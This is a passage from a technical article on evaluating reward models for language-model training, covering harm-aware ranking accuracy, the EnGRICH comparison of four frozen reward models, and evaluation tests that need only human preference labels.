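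Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language models they were built on. A gold model may therefore favour a policy from its own family. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests rewards for individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve. A benchmark that predicts these results better is more useful for choosing a reward model, but PPO results depend on both the reward and PPO, so predicting them does not separate reward misalignment from reinforcement learning failure.

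### Harm-aware ranking accuracy

Shang and colleagues' categories of harmful, benign and beneficial errors suggest a way to adapt the benchmark to the policy. Ordinary ranking accuracy is the share of examples in which the preferred answer has a higher learned reward than every rejected one. Harm-aware ranking accuracy counts an example as correct if

highest reward of a rejected answer < max(reward of the preferred answer, V)

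where V is the average learned reward of answers sampled from the starting policy for that prompt. Errors below this average are usually benign.

For example, a reward model might score the preferred answer 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. If V is 0.5, harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct, because training pushes the policy away from both answers. If V is 0.3, training may favour the rejected answer, so the example counts as an error under both measures.

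Shang and colleagues tested the measure with 13 reward models and four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each language model three times with each reward model, using a policy gradient method called RLOO, and measured the improvement with ArmoRM as the gold model. For each language model, they computed the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced. They also calculated how much improvement a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model instead of the one that produced the most improvement. If the best reward model raises the gold score by 2 and the chosen one raises it by 1.5, the loss is 25%.

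Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher correlation and led to a smaller loss than ordinary accuracy. The pattern held with a different gold model and with a GPT model as the judge. But every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to answers that the starting policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

They suggest the predictions were weak because a ranking shows which answer is better but not by how much, and because the labelled examples may not cover the answers that matter in training. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted results much less well than accuracy on the prompts used for training.

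The formula can also count an example as correct when training would push the policy away from the best available answer. This can happen when that answer is the preferred one but its learned reward is below V. If the labelled answers come from a much weaker model than the starting policy, nearly all the rejected ones may fall below V, in which case almost every reward model gets a high score and the measure no longer distinguishes between them.

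Since V depends on the starting policy, the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each language model. That makes sense for predicting what training will do, but it means the score doesn't measure alignment.

### Four frozen reward models in EnGRICH

*EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, is a good example of current practice. It uses four reward models that write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. All four start from the same 12-billion-parameter language model. One learned only from whether its choices were correct, and the other three also learned from human critiques in different ways.

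The researchers froze the four reward models and trained a copy of the same 4-billion-parameter policy against each for 100 steps. Each step used 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt. The reward model compared each prompt's answers in a double-elimination tournament. The best answer got a reward of 1, the worst got 0, and the others got evenly spaced values in between.

This ranking removes one source of unequal difficulty. Every reward model assigns the same set of eight numbers to eight answers, so differences in reward scale or variance can't favour one model. The ranking also discards information, because a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one can be one place apart.

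Before training, the policy scored 84.8 on IFEval, 39.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.2 on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. The table shows the change in each score, in points.

| Reward model used for training | Change on IFEval | Change on AlpacaEval 2 | Change on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices only | −1.1 | +0.9 | +4.0 |
| RC-GRPO | −1.3 | +0.6 | +3.6 |
| RM-NLHF | −0.7 | +0.8 | +4.5 |
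| EnGRICH | +2.2 | +3.2 | +6.2 |

IFEval uses a program to check whether responses follow precise instructions, and the other two tests use language models as judges. None of the evaluators is one of the four reward models, so a policy can't score well simply by exploiting the reward it trained on. But the judges could share a weakness with the reward models, such as a bias toward confident prose.

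The result supports the conclusion that EnGRICH's reward model was the most useful of the four for this starting policy, tournament and training length. The comparison doesn't need a policy trained on R, because T would cancel. If the evaluators are accurate, the difference between two policies' scores is the difference in M + L.

The size of the advantage is less certain. IFEval has 541 prompts, so EnGRICH's lead of about 3 points over RM-NLHF amounts to 16 prompts, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The paper reports one score per reward model on each test, with no spread between training runs, so it doesn't show how much another seed would change the order.

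The result also does not establish that EnGRICH's reward is better aligned. The other three rewards may just be harder to learn from in 100 steps. EnGRICH's reward model could also give its highest score to a terrible answer that the policy almost never produces so early in training. Training for longer and from a second starting policy would test these possibilities.

The verification test would need no new training here. If RM-NLHF's reward model scores the answers of the policy trained on EnGRICH higher than those of the policy trained on RM-NLHF, training on RM-NLHF failed to maximize its reward. Otherwise, that reward model does not rank the two policies as the evaluators did.

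### Tests that need only preference labels

Many of the earlier tests still work if people can compare outputs but nobody can write down R.

| Test | How to run it with preference labels |
|---|---|
| Optimization verification test | Find answers that people prefer to the trained policy's answers, and score both with R̂ |
| Best-of-n sampling | Let people and R̂ choose from the same few candidates, then let people compare R̂'s choices as n grows |
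| Shortfall from the closed-form optimum | Use only R̂, the starting policy and the penalty, since this part doesn't involve R |
| Retraining, random rewards and good starts | Run the same training arms and let people compare the final policies |
| Crossed optimizers | Replace true return with the preference rate against one fixed policy |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Let people rank several answers to the same prompt, using prompts kept out of reward learning |

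When n is small, best-of-n can also supply a limited version of the missing arm. With four candidates, a person can pick the best one directly, which shows what selection by R would have achieved. Nobody can do this with 1,000 candidates, so a large n shows only whether the candidates R̂ selects get better or worse.

EPIC, DARD and STARC need numerical values for R, so with preference labels alone they can only compare one learned reward with another. Measuring T requires a policy trained on R. Researchers can use a gold model in place of R for both, but the results then describe the gold model's preferences.

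The verification test is the easiest of these to run on an existing chatbot, and it works best one prompt at a time, as in Ng's speech recognition example. Suppose people prefer a reference answer to the chatbot's answer on 200 prompts. If R̂ scores the reference answer higher on 150 of them, training failed to find answers with a higher learned reward on those prompts. On the other 50, R̂ scores the chatbot's answer higher or ties the two, which doesn't match the raters' preference. As before, the scores should include the KL penalty.
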